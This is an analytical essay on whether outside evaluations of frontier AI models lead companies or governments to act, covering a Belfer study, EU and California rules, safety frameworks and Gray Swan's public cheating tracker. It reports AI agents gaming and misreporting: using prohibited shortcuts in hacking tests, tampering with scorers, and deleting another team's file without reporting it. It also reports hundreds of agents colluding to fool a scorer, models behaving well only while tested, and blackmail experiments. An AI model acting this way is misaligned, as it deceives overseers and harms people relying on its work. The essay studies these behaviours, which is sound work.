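In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies or governments had acted on evaluation results. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard, as defined in developers' own safety policies. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.

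A company's response counted as adequate only if the company made a specific change in proportion to the risk, such as modifying the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and credit the finding. Companies responded adequately to 25 of the 179 findings (14%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

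The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because a company can fix a fault quietly, or fix it before the report comes out if the evaluator warned it privately. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the public record would be the same. The count could also overstate evaluators' influence, since a company that credits an outside report may already have known about the problem. The study covers only safety hazards, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary benchmark scores.

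The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety, because a company may make its users safer by fixing a fault without saying so. Nobody outside the company can then check that the fix works. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up.

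*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one such procedure. The company would document what it had done and why, and send this to the outside verifier and to the public body that supervises verifiers. The verifier would then test the system again, in the settings where people use it, and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems. This would replace guesswork about silent fixes with a record, although the full record would go to the company and the supervising body, not necessarily to the public.

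### From a result to a decision

Some evidence suggests that safety concerns can hold up a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told Fortune (2025) that the committee can ask the company to delay a model until certain protections are in place. He later testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), in *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相*, reports that OpenAI dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of a safety review. Neither account gives an outside evaluation as the cause, and OpenAI's own tests could have led to these decisions.

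Anthropic's quick response to some of METR's findings in March is a better example of an outside result changing what a developer did. But METR was working inside the company and could report the flaws directly, so publication may have contributed little to that response.

Customers may pay more attention to public scores. Artificial Analysis's rankings presumably affect some of its subscribers' purchases, but it is hard to trace a customer's switch to a score because prices and features change at the same time. Insurers could tie coverage directly to evaluation by requiring an audit before they insure a company that relies on AI. In January this was still a forecast by Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded an institute to promote such audits, and so has an interest in the forecast coming true. He told Fortune (2026) that he had many conversations with insurers. One of them, the AI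 Underwriting Company, has donated to his institute.

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but decided not to release it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what weight, if any, officials give to published results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

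Publication has most visibly affected the evaluators. Arena changed its rules within a month of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks after the FrontierMath dispute, and SWE-bench's maintainers removed the project history that let models look up known fixes. Evaluators have good reason to respond, because an evaluator has little to offer if people think it is unfair. Changing a rule also costs far less than delaying a model, and a developer that receives a bad safety result may have to give up revenue to deal with it.

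Campaigners don't necessarily find scores useful either. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, explains that the group now rarely mentions evaluation organisations. It finds experts' warnings about extinction more useful, along with vivid experiments such as the one in which Anthropic found that models would resort to blackmail. The article also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that a product is safe before selling it. If AI companies may release any model that outsiders haven't proved dangerous, a shortage of evaluators benefits those companies. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary evaluation, but a law could put the burden of proof on companies and still use the same tests.

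### Reasons to set a result aside

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outside evaluators can produce useful results now that leading companies have promised them access to company operations. The title's distinction matters because a company can get credit for openness on the day it announces an agreement, months before evaluators have found anything. Evaluators with access still have to design a test that the company could fail, get the data the test needs, and publish enough for readers to judge the result. METR had remarkable access to Anthropic, but the company's redactions left readers with only part of the evidence. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will lead to meaningful oversight.

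Huo (2026), in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds many open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outsiders. Doubts about either give a company or government a reason to set aside a result it doesn't like, and there is evidence for both doubts.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AISI, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the hacking tests, in which models search simulated computer systems for hidden strings of text. The institute had set clear rules, but all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. An official who wants to restrict a model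 because of its hacking score first has to know how much of that score came from cheating.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. Developers carried out 68% of them internally, which leaves an average of about two per card from anyone else. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and the developer under evaluation sometimes helps to fund them. Some evaluators have also faced political attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Those ties make it easier for opponents to dismiss a measurement, though they don't make the measurement wrong.

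### What the law requires

Public results would have more effect if the law required companies to obtain and respond to them. European Union law goes further than California's toward requiring companies to obtain results, but California's goes further toward requiring them to publish results.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code, besides doing its own tests, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

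California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require any outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by reporting that there was none.

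Neither approach guarantees the public a detailed outside report. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks it examined gave little guidance on what a rigorous report should contain.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, so it matters what those frameworks promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't just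 due to an impossible standard.

Most companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". This wording was a particular problem because a regulator would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and few said who could overrule a decision to go ahead. The assessment covers only written promises, so a company may do more than its framework says, but outsiders could not hold it to those extra measures.

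A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, and the trend seems to have continued. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which publicly grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Competition may explain these changes better than fear of fines, but public grades evidently didn't prevent them.

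California could reduce the problem by deciding what a framework must contain and what counts as a violation, which remains unclear. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

### When the score becomes the target

Companies sometimes respond to public assessments. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that they respond most when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Supporters of publication want companies to respond, but the same pressure can lead a developer to improve the score without improving the model.

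Suppose a developer has ten units of effort. Raising a model's general ability by one point takes two units, and raising its score on one public test by one point, through practice on similar questions, takes one. If the developer puts all its effort into general ability, the score rises by five points and the model also gets better at everything else. Practice alone would raise the score by ten points, and so do more for the model's public ranking, but it would give customers almost nothing.

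Evaluators can make narrow practice for a test less effective by keeping questions private or replacing them often. Combining many tests into an index also reduces the effect of a gain on any one of them, but such a gain can still change the ranking. Ten extra points on a test with 15% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index would add 1.5 points to the total, more than the one point that separated the top two models when version 5 came out.

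It is usually hard to tell from a score whether developers made a model more capable in general or trained it for that type of test. On ARC Prize's puzzle games, the standard score rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. Developers probably both built models that learn unfamiliar games much better and trained them heavily on games of this type. Performance on work that no developer has prepared for, such as the tasks Hong took from Epoch AI's own work, is a better guide to general ability.

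### A public ranking of cheating

Optimising for the score on a test of behaviour can be what the public wants. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

The cheating test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected also count as cheating.

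| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weights models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's score is just outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the order at the top is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

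These results show how often models cheat, which a ranking of ability leaves out. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, but the Gemini 4 models cheated at least about twice as often as Opus 5.5. A buyer who plans to let an agent work unsupervised may care more about that difference than about one point on the index. The cheating rate also helps readers interpret other tests, because a high score means less if the model often takes shortcuts.

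A single safety score would hide a lot, because a model that behaves well in one respect may behave badly in another. For example, Google's newest models did poorly on cheating compared with OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

Cheating on a test can also have consequences outside the test. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July began with agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the general argument that a model that cheats in this way is a warning about "settings where the stakes are higher".

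The tracker hasn't had time to influence anyone, but the newer models in the table already cheat less than some older ones. OpenAI's improvement stands out because METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated. METR's published result may have pushed OpenAI to fix the problem, but the tracker and METR use different tests, and the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a far more urgent reason. The Belfer Center researchers faced the same difficulty with silent fixes, because nobody outside a company knows why its model improved after a bad report.

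Behaviour scores have their own weakness as targets, because a model can do well on a cheating test by recognising the test and not cheating until it ends. A mathematics test at least requires the right answers, even if the model has memorised them. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes them harder to train on, but a model could still learn what artificial tasks tend to look like.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October hacking contest. The tracker's change log also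 lists a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, so Meta seems to have contributed in some way.

Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as co-founder and chief scientist, and he also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. His company ranked an OpenAI model first. Nothing suggests that he influenced the result, and Google's last place suggests that being a client doesn't secure a good score. But readers should see his role at OpenAI next to the ranking.

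Gray Swan releases its charts and their data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The data include results for each model and each test environment, so outsiders can check whether a model's high rate comes from one unusual environment. Without the private scenarios, they can't judge whether Gray Swan was right to count a particular action as cheating, which matters more here than on an exam with an answer key. Deleting another team's file without telling anyone is easy to classify, but other cases may depend on how clearly the instructions set the boundary. A second evaluator with no ties to OpenAI could run its own scenarios on the same 20 models and see whether they rank in the same order.
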